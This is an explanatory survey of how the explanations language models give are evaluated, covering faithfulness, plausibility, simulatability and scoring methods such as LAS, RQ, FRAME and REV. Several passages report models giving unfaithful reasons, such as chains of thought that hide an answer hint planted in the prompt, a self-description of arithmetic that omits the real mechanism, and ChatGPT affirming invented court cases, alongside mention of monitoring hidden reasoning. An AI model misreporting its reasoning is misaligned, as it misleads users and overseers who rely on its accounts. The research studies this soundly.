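# Judging the explanations language models give: faithfulness, usefulness and their relation to accuracy

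## What a model's stated reasons are and what can be measured about them

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. When asked a question, it often gives reasons with its answer. The model generates these reasons as text too, and nothing guarantees that they are true or that they match the computation behind the answer. A right answer can therefore come with reasons that are empty, false or irrelevant. Counting right answers does not detect this, so researchers have built separate measures for the reasons.

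The input is the text the model receives. The predicted label is the answer the model gives, and the gold label is the answer the dataset's makers count as correct. Accuracy is the share of predicted labels that match the gold labels. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) describes an explanation as an answer to the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" People who write explanations for a dataset usually explain the gold label, while a model usually explains the label it predicted, which may be wrong.

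*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a test of common sense: "Where can personal [sic] mushrooms be kept fresh?" The gold label is "refrigerator".

### Kinds of explanation

The oldest and simplest kind is the extractive rationale, a selection of words from the input. If a film review calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous", those two words explain the label "negative" quite well. Wiegreffe and Marasović list the usual requirements. The selection should be short and sufficient, meaning that the chosen words alone would support the prediction. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the supporting evidence. For the mushrooms, an extractive rationale could offer little more than "mushrooms" and "kept fresh", because the explanatory fact, that cold slows spoilage, is not in the question.

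A free-text rationale, which the model writes in its own words, can include a fact that is not in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović also describe structured explanations, which are written in ordinary language but under constraints, such as having to form a chain of separate facts. Some researchers object to the word "rationale" because it suggests human-like intent, and prefer "highlights" for the extractive kind. "Rationale" is still used, and it can simply mean a piece of text offered as the reason for an answer.

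*e-SNLI* (2018), by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, was an early large collection of free-text rationales. It extended a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, with crowd workers' explanations of why each label was right. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker explained that holding a stick requires hands. Camburu and colleagues chose ordinary language over formal logic partly because end users can read it and annotators need no training to write it. They also built some models that predict a label and then explain it, and others that write an explanation first and predict the label from it.

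A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, while a chain of thought comes before it. The term "chain of thought" spread after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put worked examples with written-out intermediate steps into the prompt and let the model imitate the format on new questions. One example asks where Sammy should go to find people. The steps rule out the race track, the desert, the apartment and the roadblock before the example gives the answer, "populated areas". Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as a window into the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but they left open how to fully characterise the underlying computation.

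A chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model generates the answer with that text already in its context, but this doesn't prove that it did. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer and can't change it. In "post-hoc explanation", the term "post-hoc" describes only the text's position, but elsewhere it can describe what caused the text. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines "post-hoc reasoning" as steps constructed to justify a predetermined answer, and applies the term to chains of thought even though they appear before the answer.

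Reasoning models turned the chain of thought from a prompting technique into a product of training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model taught through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write a long internal chain of thought before replying. Users saw a model-written summary instead of the chain itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep the raw text from the public. One answer may therefore come with three different texts: a hidden chain of thought, a summary of it, and any reasons given in the reply. Testing one text gives little information about the others. The hidden chain may be exactly what someone monitoring the model wants, but it isn't needed to check whether a reply helps its reader.

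People read these texts for several practical reasons. OpenAI hopes to monitor hidden chains of thought, for example for signs that a model is manipulating the user, provided they are "faithful and legible". Doctors, lawyers and scientists may be given a model's justification as evidence for a conclusion they have to act on. Other readers include developers looking for faults, regulators auditing automated decisions, and people who may want to contest decisions that affect them (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*).

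### Four explanations for one answer

Suppose a model answers "refrigerator". It might give any of the four explanations below. The vacuous one comes from Chen and colleagues, and the others are invented for illustration.

- Informative: "Mushrooms are moist and spoil quickly in warm air. A refrigerator is cold, and cold slows spoilage."
- Vacuous: "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."
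- Contradictory: "Cold ruins mushrooms. They keep best on an open shelf at room temperature."
- Convincing but unrelated to what drove the model: "Grocers keep mushrooms on chilled shelves, and a refrigerator gives the same conditions at home." In this case the prompt also contained a note giving the answer as "refrigerator", and the model chose that option because of the note.

All four explanations accompany the same correct answer, so accuracy is the same for each. A careful reader can spot the vacuous explanation, which only restates the question and answer as a sentence. People write vacuous explanations too, and Camburu and colleagues had to filter out ones that merely joined the two given sentences with a word like "implies". The contradictory explanation is also easy to catch, because its reasoning supports a shelf rather than the answer given.

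The explanation about grocers is harder to judge. Its text is about as good as that of the informative one, but it leaves out the note, and a reader can't detect that omission from the text alone. Anthropic compares this situation to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. If the student then writes out a line of reasoning without mentioning the note, the reasoning may be sound and still misrepresent how the student chose the answer.

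### Five properties and the people who need them

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think a yes-or-no test is too strict. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. Faithfulness matters most to auditors. If a bank's model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's income, the auditor needs to know whether income determined the decision. The explanation about grocers is not faithful. The vacuous one is hard to classify because it gives no reason that anyone could compare with the model's workings.

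Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but they can't judge faithfulness that way, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement of explanations kept out of faithfulness tests. To show the harm of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

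Informativeness is how much new information an explanation adds in support of the answer, beyond what the question and answer already contain. A vacuous rationale only restates them, so it gives the user nothing new. Chen and colleagues' measure, REV, uses a vacuous rationale as its zero point. An informative explanation can still be false. For example, "A refrigerator's light stops mushrooms from rotting" adds a false claim to the question and answer.

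Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives them different answers. An explanation of the first answer that mentioned age would have helped an observer predict the second. In a test, a predictor (a person or another model) guesses the model's answer to an altered question, called a counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. Developers care about simulatability because they need to know how a model will behave on inputs they have not tried. If a model answers "refrigerator" and explains that cold slows spoilage, a reader will expect the same answer when the question is about fresh berries. The reader will be wrong if the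 model was actually following a note and the next note names the cellar. Mayne and colleagues therefore treat how much the explanation improves predictions as a measure of faithfulness, though they observe only the model's behaviour and not the process behind it.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines verifiability as how well an explanation lets a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The intended reader is a user deciding whether to trust a particular reply. Simulatability tests instead measure how well a reader can predict the model. A bad explanation can score well on verifiability. Suppose the model answers "windowsill" and explains that mushrooms are plants and need sunlight. Anyone who knows that mushrooms are fungi will see the mistake at once. A more plausible explanation, such as that fresh air prevents rot, might have led the same reader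 to accept the wrong answer.

Of these five definitions, only the one for verifiability refers to whether the answer is correct. The other four apply equally to right and wrong answers.

### Correct answers, faithful explanations, and the word "orthogonal"

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The mushroom question, with "windowsill" added as an option, can illustrate all four combinations of correct or incorrect answers with faithful or unfaithful explanations.

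| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | The model answers "refrigerator" and says that cold slows spoilage. A learned link between cold and freshness did produce the answer. | The model answers "refrigerator" because a note in the prompt named it, and says that grocers chill their mushrooms. |
| **Wrong answer** | The model answers "windowsill" and says that mushrooms are plants and need light. That false link did produce the answer. | The model answers "windowsill" because a note in the prompt named it, and says that moving air prevents rot. |

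Accuracy distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones (the table's rows), but not faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (its columns). The correct answer with the unfaithful explanation counts as a success, even though the model might answer wrongly if the note were removed. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine, "You want the right answer for the right reason". The wrong answer with the faithful explanation counts as a failure, but it is probably the most useful entry in the table for a developer because it shows which false link needs correcting.

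The table simplifies what happens in practice. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and nobody can look up the right-hand column because, as Shen and colleagues stress, the model's internal reasoning can't be observed directly. Researchers have to infer it from traces in the text or from how the model behaves when they change something.

Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, REV. It can give a good score to a rationale for a wrong answer, provided the rationale supports that answer and adds something to it. They conclude that REV cannot replace accuracy and call it "an orthogonal metric". Their argument shows that the two measures are logically independent, meaning that the value of one does not fix the value of the other. The measures could still be correlated, although "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated in statistics.

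Tall people tend to be heavier, although neither height nor weight determines the other. The same can be true of answers and explanations, as in these invented counts for two models that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| | Correct, faithful | Correct, unfaithful | Wrong, faithful | Wrong, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Model B | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

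For model A, 60% of the correct answers (48 of 80) and 60% of the wrong ones (12 of 20) have faithful explanations. The correlation between correctness and faithfulness is therefore zero, and knowing that an answer is correct doesn't help predict whether its explanation is faithful. For model B, the shares are 80% and 20%, and the correlation is about 0.51. A correct answer from model B is some reason to expect a faithful explanation, although one in five correct answers has an unfaithful one. Correctness and faithfulness are still logically independent in both models, because all four combinations occur in each.

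The two models also have the same accuracy, 80%, but different overall rates of faithfulness, 60% and 68%. Comparing models can give a different result from comparing one model's answers. Within every model, correct answers might tend to have more faithful explanations than incorrect ones, while the more accurate models have less faithful explanations overall.

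## Rival standards for a good rationale

Even once faithfulness and informativeness are defined, it remains open which of them a rationale ought to have. Researchers have proposed six main standards: a good rationale resembles what a person would write, supports the model's answer, adds information, makes true claims, reports what caused the answer, or helps its reader do something. Each standard has a serious argument behind it, but a rationale can meet any one of them and still fail another.

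### Resemblance to what a person would write

People supply the gold labels for most language tasks, so it seems natural to let them supply the gold reasons too. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, describe comparison with human reasons as one of the two main ways to evaluate a model's rationales. Once crowd workers have written or highlighted their reasons, a program can score any number of models by how closely their rationales match. Because this takes little further effort, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, accept such scoring as a short-term step, but they warn that two texts can share most of their words and differ in meaning.

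A model's rationale can match a human one exactly and still explain nothing, because the human one may explain nothing either. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) quotes an example from e-SNLI, a collection of explanations written by crowd workers. One sentence says that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and a second says that men are attending a festival. Asked why the second follows from the first, the worker wrote "The men are attending the festival," which just repeats the second sentence.

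Tan doubts that people can supply a standard at all. Explaining takes more understanding than predicting. Most drivers know that the car will start when they turn the key, but few could explain in detail why. People also misreport their own reasons, for example by citing legitimate information to justify an admissions decision that was based on race. And researchers ask annotators different questions. For film reviews, one team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment.

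The standard of "what a person would write" can vary even for a single set of questions. *CommonsenseQA*, a multiple-choice test of common sense, has two collections of human explanations, CoS-E and ECQA. According to *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), researchers released ECQA because the earlier CoS-E had quality problems. ECQA's annotators also had to explain why the other options were wrong. A model's rationale could easily resemble the explanations in one collection but not those in the other.

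### How human rationales score on automatic measures

Carton and colleagues took human rationales and gave them the tests that researchers normally give to machine ones. They used six datasets of extractive rationales and four kinds of classifier, from simple logistic regression to RoBERTa, a neural language model. Sufficiency asks how much of the classifier's confidence in its prediction survives when it sees only the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness asks how much confidence it loses when those words are missing. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicted from the full text, then:

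sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlighted words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(remaining words only))

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a faithful rationale should score high on both. Suppose the probability is 0.9 with the full text, 0.6 with the highlighted words and 0.5 with the rest. Sufficiency is then 0.7 and comprehensiveness 0.4.

Human rationales often scored poorly. RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, but in five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for either of the simple classifiers, logistic regression and random forests. Their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa and lower for the simple classifiers.

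Some sufficiency scores were low because annotators left out necessary words. One text described the album *No Way Out*, and the claim to check was that it came out in 1997. The annotator didn't highlight the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. Other scores were low because of the classifier used to measure sufficiency. In one sentence pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" down on it in the other. Only those two words contradict each other, but the classifier hadn't learned that they conflict, so a rationale that highlighted them scored 0.002. Scores could also be too high when a comment contained no personal attack. Annotators had nothing to highlight, and the classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so one empty rationale scored 0.971.

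Carton and colleagues therefore rescaled both scores against the classifier's behaviour on an empty input. After rescaling, the rationales for harmless comments scored barely better than no rationale. The researchers also found that a sufficiency score below 1 needn't mean the highlighted text is poor evidence. On one reading-comprehension dataset, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, yet RoBERTa was more accurate with the human-chosen sentences alone than with the full text.

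They conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard". The annotators were explaining why a label was right, whereas sufficiency and comprehensiveness describe how one particular classifier responds to words, so there was little reason to expect the two to agree. Resemblance to a human rationale is some evidence that a model's rationale is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

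Human-written explanations are still useful as examples of reasons that readers accept, preferably with several per question. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that hate speech annotators give different labels and reasons depending on their backgrounds and values, so using a single reference explanation treats one valid view as the only one.

### Support, new information and truth

The argument for requiring a rationale to support the answer is that a text that doesn't favour the answer isn't a reason for it. Earlier measures that Chen and colleagues review apply this standard by checking whether a second model predicts the answer more accurately when given the rationale. "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" would score well on these measures, even though it is vacuous, because it points clearly to the label "entailment".

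With REV, Chen and colleagues also require new information, since a restatement explains nothing, but they count it only if it bears on the label. Another e-SNLI explanation that Tan quotes shows why that condition is needed. The annotator had to explain why a sentence about spectators watching bikers on a stone road implies that the bikers are on a stone road, and wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition. That is new information, but it doesn't show what the road is made of.

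A rationale can support the answer, add to it and still be false. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recounts the case of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were and that they could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The reply supported the earlier output and added new information, but it was false. The best argument for requiring rationales to be true, whatever else they do, is that readers act on them.

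Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list soundness as one requirement for an explanation, meaning that its steps must follow the rules of logic, law or whatever field applies. They also report a case in which a sound explanation misdescribes what the model did. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found components that worked like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, alongside others that calculated. Asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is sound and gives 95, but the description omits the lookup.

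### What caused the answer

Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while the car's chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. They use the example to show how engineers could end up debugging the wrong failure. In their view, an explanation that is true and looks helpful may be worse than none if it describes something other than how the system reached its decision.

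Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests shouldn't rely on people's approval, because readers who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. For much the same reason, annotators can't supply correct explanations to test against. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out gold labels, because a model's wrong answers need explaining as much as its right ones, and using gold labels tends to reward explanations of what the model should have done.

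Jacovi and Goldberg prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes-or-no verdict, partly because a determined critic can nearly always find an input for which an explanation is wrong. They consider a literature of such counterexamples unproductive and would rather know where a method is faithful enough to use. It might be adequate for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others. They left building a scale of faithfulness to later work. Their argument shows that perfect faithfulness is an unreasonable demand, but not how much faithfulness is enough, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

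### Usefulness to the reader

Schlegel and colleagues define usefulness as what an explanation adds to the prediction when someone has a decision to make. They argue that the other standards are only stand-ins for this one. For example, someone might find an explanation of why a social media post is misleading plausible and faithful, but still share the post.

Usefulness doesn't imply faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight is a false claim about the model. Better decisions by users are therefore the evidence that a test of usefulness needs, but they are not evidence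 of faithfulness.

### The sceptical case

Sarkar argues that a language model's explanation of its own output can't be faithful except by luck. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts text piece by piece until it has something that fits the request. It doesn't inspect the training data, the parameters or the internal activity that produced the first output. Sarkar reasons that if this information isn't available to the model while it writes, it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change both texts, but it doesn't connect the explanation to the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

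The argument depends on an empirical condition, which researchers have since tested. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal computations did so more accurately than other models trained for the same task, although they often needed the training to be able to do it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently, and that some apparent introspection is certainly made up.

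Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more skeptical of such results. In one kind of experiment, models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal states. A simple classifier given only the input did as well or better, so the task required no inside knowledge. In another, Claude models could sometimes detect whether researchers had altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on four open-weight models and added trials in which only the prompt was manipulative. The models often reported tampering in those trials too, which suggests that they were noticing something unusual rather than the tampering itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the results on privileged access mixed.

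This makes "theoretically impossible" seem too strong. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour slightly better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so even ordinary explanations seem to contain a little information about the model that other models lack. Singh and colleagues also ask for more than faithfulness requires. They want evidence that a model represents its own states as states, but an explanation that names the right cause is faithful however the model came to write it. Sarkar's practical warning still holds, because a confident self-explanation is no sign that the model has checked anything.

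Barez and colleagues reach a similar position on different grounds. They cite observed mismatches, such as the addition example, and the design of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer runs many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of steps, so the text can describe at most one of several paths by which the model reached its answer. They also estimate how often researchers overlook this. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among medical papers and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems.

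Barez and colleagues give milder advice than their title suggests. They want people to keep using chains of thought to communicate, but to stop relying on them for interpretability without also checking what caused the answer.

In their 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues describe self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They accept Sarkar's argument about access and add two more. Asking for an explanation may change the decision it is supposed to explain, and models tend to flatter users and make things up. They also hold that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. Many of these tests alter the input and watch the output, and Jacovi and Goldberg had identified three assumptions behind such methods. Herrewijnen and colleagues reject all three for language models:

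- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But one language model can give different answers and different explanations each time it runs on the same prompt.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. It may go on predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has gone.

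These are good reasons to run a test many times and measure how much meaningless edits change the answer, but weaker reasons to give up on testing. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that the last objection can also support testing. If the prediction stays the same without the words an explanation marks as important, the test may have detected an unfaithful explanation.

They propose judging explanations by "actionability" as well, meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. A model could translate a technical but faithful analysis into plain language, lay out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis while leaving the decision to the doctor, or supply a group with opposing arguments. To evaluate the second use, for instance, they suggest comparing people's accuracy, workload and harmful overrides with and without explanations. This is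 an opinion paper and reports no such experiments.

Herrewijnen and colleagues say actionability complements faithfulness but can't replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also advise treating self-explanations as arguments whose value doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These positions are in tension. Both can be right, but probably not about the same uses. A doctor can check an argument about a diagnosis against the patient's test results, so it matters little how the model produced the argument. A rejected loan applicant who is told to raise their income needs low income to be the real reason for the rejection.

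### Explanations that are not transcripts

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to Barez and colleagues that critics have confused unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Turning a vast parallel computation into a few readable sentences means leaving most of it out. Omitting some causes doesn't make an explanation wrong about the causes it names. Human explanations of human behaviour are incomplete too. Sarkar himself notes that they rarely mention neurology and still serve their purpose.

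Anyone who defends omissions as harmless compression needs a way to tell them from misleading gaps. Zaman and Srivastava put hints into prompts and reasoned that if a chain of thought omits a hint merely for brevity, some of the model's other attempts should mention it. When they attributed the hint to a Stanford professor, the small model gemma-3-4b-it had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in marks beside the options. Brevity may therefore explain some omissions but not others. Even when it does, a user normally gets only one attempt, which may leave out the hint.

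The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues ask for completeness but say that a chain of thought needn't map one-to-one onto the computation, provided it gives enough insight for the task. The two sides still disagree about whether the missing part mattered. One way to find out is to test simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the model's behavior from the explanation. Mayne and colleagues do this with their Normalized Simulatability Gain. A component-by-component description of the addition example would be closer to a transcript of the computation, but most readers could predict nothing from it.

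### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Several of these disputes are factual, and experiments can help resolve them. They include whether models have access to their own workings, whether a particular omission comes from brevity, and how far the standards conflict in practice. On the last question, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that plausibility to human readers and faithfulness on current measures need not improve together, though this could change with different models or measures.

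Part of the disagreement is over what "faithful" means, and neither side needs to be mistaken about the model for it to arise. Suppose a model answers "windowsill" because it has learned to link mushrooms with sunlight, and it gives that link as its reason. Jacovi and Goldberg count this explanation as faithful, but Barez and colleagues do not, because they also require the reasoning to be sound.

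Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the model did. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor with one patient to treat may find this an excellent rationale, because the doctor can check the textbook reasoning. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know about the copying, since the model may fail on a patient unlike any it was trained on. Facts can still show that a rationale doesn't serve its purpose. If such explanations turned out to make doctors accept wrong diagnoses as readily as right ones, they would fail the doctor too.

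## Measuring how well a rationale supports an answer and what it adds

Support for the answer and new information are the easiest of these standards to turn into an automatic score, because both should show up in how well another model predicts the answer. Chen and colleagues write the common recipe as a subtraction:

score = performance with the input and the rationale − performance with the input alone

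The evaluator, the model that makes the predictions, is usually a small language model separate from the one that answered the question. Researchers train it beforehand on questions, rationales and labels. Measures of this kind differ in which label the evaluator predicts, what it receives as a baseline, and whether performance is measured as accuracy or probability. These choices determine whether a vacuous rationale scores high or low.

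### Predicting the model's own answer

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (LAS) as an alternative to BLEU, which scores a text by how many phrases it shares with a human one. If the gold label is A but the model predicts B, an explanation that supports A, as the human one does, will score higher on BLEU. But that explanation doesn't explain the model's answer. LAS therefore has the evaluator predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. It is a simulatability test that uses the original question rather than an altered one.

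An evaluator can succeed without learning anything from the explanation. The question may be so easy that the answer is predictable from it alone, and subtracting the baseline corrects for that. The explanation may also simply state the answer, which is label leakage. To detect leakage, Hase and colleagues give the evaluator the explanation without the question. If it still predicts the model's answer, they count the explanation as leaking. They then work out the improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the plain average of the two:

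LAS = ½ × (improvement for leaking explanations + improvement for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the evaluator's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 10 don't leak and lower it from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy improves by 26 points, but LAS is only 10 because it averages the changes for the two groups, +30 and −10, with equal weight despite their different sizes.

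That weighting matters because most explanations leak. By the evaluator's estimate, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI leaked. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. They want to know what else its content contributes. But when 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%, which probably helps explain why some of their e-SNLI scores are so uncertain.

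Human explanations scored 4.31 points on e-SNLI and 14.73 on CoS-E. The best of four explaining models, all built on T5, wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. It scored 6.74 ± 4.53 and 10.32 ± 3.39, roughly as well as people. Another model wrote its explanations without taking its own answer into account and scored −15.83 and −7.07, so its explanations often misled the evaluator. Human explanations could mislead too. For a question about when people buy more products, the correct answer was "economic boom", but the human explanation, "being able to use", just repeated another option and turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

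Three of the researchers checked the method by acting as the evaluator on 600 examples. Their judgements of which explanations leaked the answer matched the model's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The correlation was only 0.29 for the improvement on individual examples. Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality had little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. People may like explanations that state the answer, or good explanations may tend to make it clear, but the ratings don't show which.

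### Predicting the gold label

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, kept the subtraction but had the evaluator predict the gold label. Their measure, Rationale Quality (RQ), is the evaluator's accuracy with the input and rationale minus its accuracy with the input alone. They used the gold label because they were adding noise to the model's input, and with enough noise the model produced strings such as "a hamburger is a hamburger" with no usable answer to predict. One of the researchers scored 60 examples from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5% of them.

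Human rationales scored 7.77 points on e-SNLI, and 21.26 and 19.09 on two versions of CoS-E. A T5 model that produced an answer and a rationale together scored −0.86, −6.21 and −6.06. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from a bad rationale or a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is "refrigerator", but the model answers "windowsill" and explains that mushrooms need light. If this rationale changes the evaluator's answer from "refrigerator" to "windowsill", RQ is −1, even though the rationale supported the model's answer. The T5 model answered only 65% and 56% of the questions in the two CoS-E test sets correctly, so wrong answers probably account for a good part of its negative scores.

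The same experiments show why the evaluator needs the question. On the later version of CoS-E, an evaluator chose the right answer 69% of the time when given only human rationales and 81% of the time when also given the question. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a good reason for the answer "have fun" only if the reader knows that the question is about what people eating together are trying to do.

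Wiegreffe and colleagues also used RQ to test whether a model's answers and rationales depend on each other. As they increased the noise, the quality of both stayed stable up to about the same noise level and then fell sharply. This suggests that the model produced the two by related processes. They treat such a relationship as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model could generate a false reason by the same process it used to answer.

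### Should the bare answer score highest?

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested the measures themselves. They took LAS and RQ to be measuring how consistent a rationale is with the model's answer. Nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so they used the bare predicted label as a reference rationale and proposed three axioms for a good measure:

1. It gives the reference rationale its highest score.
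2. Its score hardly changes when someone rewords the reference rationale, but changes a lot when someone alters its meaning.
3. Its score for the reference rationale stays about the same however accurate the answering model is, and whether a particular answer is right or wrong.

They tried these on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, using RQ's method and a measure like LAS but without its leakage adjustment. Neither satisfied all three axioms. On e-SNLI, giving the evaluator the model's answer should have made that answer trivial to predict, but it raised accuracy by only 9 points under the LAS-like measure and lowered it by about 2 under RQ's method. On the earlier version of CoS-E, altering the meaning of the reference rationale changed the LAS-like score by 15 points and the RQ score by 83, so the LAS-like measure did much worse on the second axiom. On e-SNLI, scores for right and wrong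 answers differed by 33 points under the LAS-like measure and 20 under RQ's method.

Chan and colleagues blame pretraining, because what the evaluators had already learned from large amounts of text gets mixed up with whatever the rationale contributes. They proposed an evaluator that starts from random weights and learns only the task. With this evaluator, the bare answer raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 55 points, and the gap between right and wrong answers shrank to about 2. Five people then tried a version of the test in which every letter in the questions was shifted one place along the alphabet, so that they couldn't use their knowledge of English. The bare answer helped them by 72 points, compared with 52 for people who read normal text.

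The new evaluator still did worse than RQ's method on the second axiom in both versions of CoS-E. An evaluator trained from scratch can learn to match a word to a label, but it probably can't interpret an argument about cold and spoilage.

Another, more basic objection to the first axiom is that a rationale merely repeating the answer, such as "refrigerator" for "refrigerator", deserves the top score only if consistency is all that matters. Chan and colleagues concede that their reference rationales reveal very little about anyone's reasoning, and they advise researchers to look beyond consistency.

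### From usable information to REV

Measuring what a rationale adds requires a definition of information. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called V-information, which counts only what a limited observer can use. V is the set of models available to the observer.

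The calculation starts from surprise. If a model gives the true label y a probability p, its surprise is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The V-entropy of a label Y given some text R is the lowest average surprise that any model in V can achieve after reading the text:

H(Y | R) = lowest average of −log f[r](y), over the models f in V

The V-information in R about Y is how much R lowers this figure, H(Y) − H(Y | R). An encrypted message has almost no V-information for an observer who can't break the code. Decrypting it creates usable information, which can't happen in classical information theory. A rationale can also create usable information for a reader who might not have worked out the reasoning alone.

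Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the idea to information beyond a baseline. They wanted to know what a network's internal representations reveal about, say, a word's part of speech, beyond what the word itself reveals. They trained one model on the baseline B and another on the baseline together with the new material R, and compared them:

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

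Chen and colleagues applied this formula to rationales, using a vacuous rationale as the baseline. To create these baselines, a T5 model turned each question and answer into a statement, such as "personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". For pairs of sentences, they used templates such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" and had a model paraphrase the results so that the evaluators couldn't simply learn the templates.

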